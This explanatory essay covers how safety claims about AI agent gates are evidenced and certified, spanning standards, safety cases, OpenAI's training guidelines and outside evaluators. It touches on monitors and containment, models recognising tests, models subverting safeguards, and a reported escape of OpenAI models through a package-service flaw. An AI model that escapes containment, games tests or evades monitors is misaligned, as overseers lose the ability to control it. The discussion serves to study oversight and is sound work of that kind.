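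People can also be trusted parts. If the gate refers doubtful transfers to a manager, the claim depends on the manager's decisions. Ray treats such referrals as equivalent to an ordinary gate only if the person never approves an action that breaks the policy. That is a lot to assume of someone who has many requests to review and little time.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Evidence for a claim can be ranked by the strongest statement it allows:

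1. *A check of each output.* If the checker is correct, its approval supports "never" for the exact program that is about to run.
2. *A proof about an implementation.* This supports "never" for one version of the code on every input, as long as the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes.
3. *A theorem about a design.* This supports "never" only for implementations that match the design. Theorems can also establish that something is impossible, which no amount of testing can do.
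4. *A statistical bound.* This supports "at most this often on average", for cases that resemble the examples.
5. *A test result.* By itself, this supports only a statement about the trials that took place.

The top two are close and work best together. Keel, for example, checks each proof that reaches the kernel, and Keel's own code also has a proof.

Test results can put a statistical bound on a gate's error rate if the trials are a random sample of future use. Suppose a gate makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The bound does not apply to attacks, because attackers choose their cases instead of drawing them at random.

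The ranking reflects what each method lets one claim, not how many faults it finds. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed code and ran tests to find their 16 bugs in systems that had machine-checked proofs.

Most published evidence on AI agents is near the bottom of the ranking. Dantas and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in only six of the 38 studies they reviewed, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other six made no empirical claim to rate. They also gave seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating, which means they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

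### A reporting standard for gates

Vendors can use "certified" for almost any of this evidence. In his July 2026 preprint, Ray restricts the word to two meanings. A gate may enforce a policy on every sequence of proposals, given correct answers to a fixed set of questions, or it may have a bound on average risk under stated assumptions. Neither meaning amounts to safety in general. He also proposes that anyone who evaluates a gate should report at least four things:

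1. The policy language, the questions whose answers the gate relies on, and any data it trusts. For the transfer cap, the trusted data include the date from the clock.
2. The target miss rate and false-block rate, not just the AUC, which measures how well a judge ranks violations above compliant actions.
3. Whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, with paired runs that could reveal changes in its behaviour.
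4. Where the calibration examples came from, why future violations should be exchangeable with them, and how much an attacker could raise the miss rate by altering what the judge reads.

The second item matters because judges with the same AUC can be very different in use. Suppose judge A gives a high score to 80% of violations and to no compliant emails, while judge B gives one to all violations and 20% of compliant emails. Both have an AUC of 0.9. Now suppose the employer wants to miss at most 5% of violations:

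| Judge | What the gate has to block | Compliant emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | All high-scoring emails and a random 75% of low-scoring ones | 75% |
| B | A random 95% of high-scoring emails | 19% |

Judge A cannot distinguish the last fifth of violations from harmless emails, so the gate has to block most harmless emails to catch most of those violations. Ray's example of a usable target is a miss rate of at most 5% with a false-block rate of at most 10%. Neither judge meets it, although their AUC of 0.9 is higher than that of any of the 23 judges in his main test.

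The list omits parts of the claim form, namely evidence that every call passes through the gate and a statement of what happens when the gate crashes. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues let a call through if their code fails, and a report on them could satisfy all four items without mentioning this. Ray calls his list a minimum, and a buyer would do well to ask for the two missing items too.

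### What institutions certify

An institution's certificate may make a claim about a product, the process that produced it or the organisation responsible. A formal guarantee is more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Whether a formal guarantee counts |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product, in a stated version and configuration | Yes; the highest level requires formal methods |
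| DO-178C with DO-333 | Aircraft software, largely through its development process | Yes; it can replace some reviews and tests |
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems and the process that produced them | Yes; the standard highly recommends formal methods at its top level |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | It can support the technical documentation, but the Act does not require it |
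| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers, through audits | At most as material for the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | No AI system; it concerns a registry of auditors | No |
| White House accord | A company's internal controls | Not specifically |

The *Common Criteria* succeeded the Orange Book as the main international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification begins with a security target, a document that resembles the claim form above. It identifies the product and states what the product protects against, what it assumes about its surroundings and which security functions it provides. A laboratory then examines the evidence at one of seven levels. The evidence is mainly functional testing at the lowest level and includes a formally verified design at the highest.

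A higher assurance level means there is stronger evidence for a claim, but it doesn't make the claim itself stronger. Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4 in 2002. Its claim followed a standard profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and excluded determined attacks by well-funded opponents. The certificate could therefore be accurate and still give a bank very little evidence about whether criminals could break in.

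The employer could have the assistant's gate certified in a similar way. The security target would cover the gate and treat the language model as part of its untrusted environment, so the evaluators would not have to analyse the model.

*DO-178C*, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for planning, design, testing and record-keeping that become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. Its supplement *DO-333* lets developers meet some of these objectives by formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and still run some tests on the computer the software is built for.

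*IEC 61508* covers electronic systems that protect people from physical harm, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It assigns each safety function to one of four levels. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

For functions needed no more than once a year, the standard instead limits the chance of failure each time they are needed, and level 1 permits up to 10%. If a leak of personal data counted as a dangerous failure, a judge that misses 5% of leaks would meet that numerical limit. But if an attacker made the assistant propose a leak every hour, the judge would miss 0.05 leaks an hour on average, which is 5,000 times the level 1 limit for frequent use. Whether the judge meets the numerical limit for level 1 therefore depends on how often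 the employer expects it to be needed.

The current edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in safety systems more broadly. It covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, much as a monitor and backup controller do. But a technical report contains guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The standards committee has been developing *ISO/IEC TS 22440* to provide requirements.

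Under the EU AI Act, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling a high-risk system. For most stand-alone uses on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval. The office assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only sends email and pays suppliers, but it could if the employer also had it rank job applicants.

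These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

Other measures concern AI companies instead of individual systems. *ISO/IEC 42001* sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors. Knowing who carried out a bad audit makes it easier to hold them responsible, but registration does not show that an audit is good.

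Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

A good audit of a company might find that it tests every gate before release, investigates incidents and lets its safety staff stop a launch. These practices make a correct gate more likely, but they do not establish that the assistant will stay within the transfer cap. Proving that it will would still not show that anyone would respond if the gate failed.

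TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. The AI industry would fund a standards body, backed by the US government, to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of this kind for early 2027. It would assess products by testing them, so a pass would mean that the testers had found no unacceptable danger in the time they had.

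### Safety cases

Most standards tell developers which evidence to produce, but a *safety case* requires them to argue that their system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

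A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. For the office assistant, the main claim might be that the expected loss from its mistakes is acceptable. The case could combine a proof of the transfer cap, a statistical bound on leaks of personal data and an estimate of invoice fraud. If the main claim needs all three, it is only as well supported as the weakest of them, which here is the fraud estimate.

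OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

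The documentation has to address three areas:

- *Alignment training.* People and AI agents review the training data and fix tasks that a model could cheat on, so that training doesn't reward cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- *Containment.* Developers strengthen the isolated environments where models train and let earlier versions of the models attack them to find gaps. They store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
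- *Monitoring.* A live system watches for known kinds of misbehaviour and alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

These measures support different kinds of claim. The automatic pause is like the rule that blocks new payments while a confirmation is overdue. The company controls the training run, so it can enforce "no training continues while a priority alert is overdue" without error, and could in principle prove that it does. But the alerts depend on a monitor that can miss misbehaviour. OpenAI asks for high recall (a low miss rate), but a rate measured on known kinds of misbehaviour may not hold for new ones. The evidence that a model is well aligned comes from tests, which are less informative if the model can recognise them.

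卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's review process for training runs. Another member of the team looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

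The dissent report responds to an old objection that people who write a case for their own system tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the work on its safety case. The people preparing the case had not seriously looked for reasons why it might be wrong.

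A required dissent at least makes someone look for such reasons. But the dissenter belongs to the same company and team, and may share their assumptions. thezvi objects that only one level of management holds vetoes, and would also give them to the board and technical staff.

He also worries that a case built from a list of risks may leave some out. OpenAI's guidelines include a plan to pause every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The plan helps only once somebody has discovered the problem, so it would not have revealed the unknown flaw in the package service through which OpenAI's models escaped in July. He suggests counting an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would take little effort. Besides giving an earlier warning, this would help the company estimate how often its safeguards are needed, which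 it has to know along with the miss rate to judge the risk.

A more basic objection is that the science isn't ready. In 2024, AISI, the UK government's AI institute, wrote that nobody should expect that year's sketches of safety cases to provide high confidence, and that the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts thought some convincing cases were possible but comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. The best reply is that even an incomplete case shows which steps lack evidence, which is more useful than a general assurance. This works only if the developer is prepared to stop when a necessary step has no good evidence. OpenAI showed some willingness to stop when it paused training and held back a finished model in September.

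### Letting outsiders check the case

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and that the assessments are meant to complement its safety cases.

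Apollo has a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

| Claim | What evidence could support |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards | A review of the training data and grading, which may miss indirect rewards |
| Strong tests do not make models subvert safeguards | A statement about the tests that Apollo ran |
| Models have not attempted subversion in use inside OpenAI | A search of the records, limited by what the search can recognise |
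| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An estimated detection rate, mostly from staged examples |

All four can be tested to some extent, but testing could not establish "never" for any of them. The last is probably the hardest to test, because successful concealment, by definition, leaves no real examples in the records.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

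Critics consider this much less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

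Von Arx's objection is strong if the aim is to find missing risks. An assessor who receives a list of claims and the relevant data can check those claims well, but may have no way to learn about a problem they leave out. The restrictions matter less for a narrow question about data Apollo already has. Apollo has promised to include sections in its reports on what the assessors could not examine, and a fair reading of the reports will therefore depend on those sections.

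### When the model, the tools or the policy change

A certificate applies to the system that the assessors examined. An AI product may change many times a year, and each change affects some claims and not others:

| Change | Transfer cap, "never" | Personal-data rule, "at most this often on average" |
|---|---|---|
| New language model in the assistant | Still valid, because the claim covers any agent | Needs new examples, since the new model may write different emails |
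| New tool | Needs a check that the tool cannot move money outside the gate | Needs a check that the tool cannot send data, or new examples if it can |
| New version of the judge | Unaffected | Needs a new threshold |
| Revised policy | Needs a new proof, unless the old one covers any cap | Needs new labels and a new threshold |

Any of these changes requires repeating the tests of how much work the assistant completes, because a gate that lets one model finish its tasks may prevent another from finishing them.

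Claims that cover any agent have a large practical advantage, because developers replace models faster than outsiders can assess them. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had prepared and cancelled a successor. Apollo's assessment takes four months, so its conclusions about a model may be out of date by the time they appear.

Older schemes distinguish small changes from large ones. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can keep a certificate after a minor change by analysing its effect on security, while a major change requires a new evaluation. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

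This works only if someone can tell a small change from a large one. For the transfer cap, the gate's designers need to consider only changes to the code, the stored totals and the payment tools. But nobody can reliably predict which of a language model's behaviours a small amount of extra training will alter, so the cautious rule is to repeat every test the claim relies on after any change.

Companies have begun to tie new reviews to stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release outside the company. The required evidence changes between stages. During training, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, but as access widens, the model's own alignment becomes more important.

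InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's December proposal for shared standards would also require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments would play.

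OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity also does not depend on what a model is connected to. If the employer gave the assistant a second payment tool outside the gate, the transfer cap would no longer hold, but the model's perplexity would be the same.
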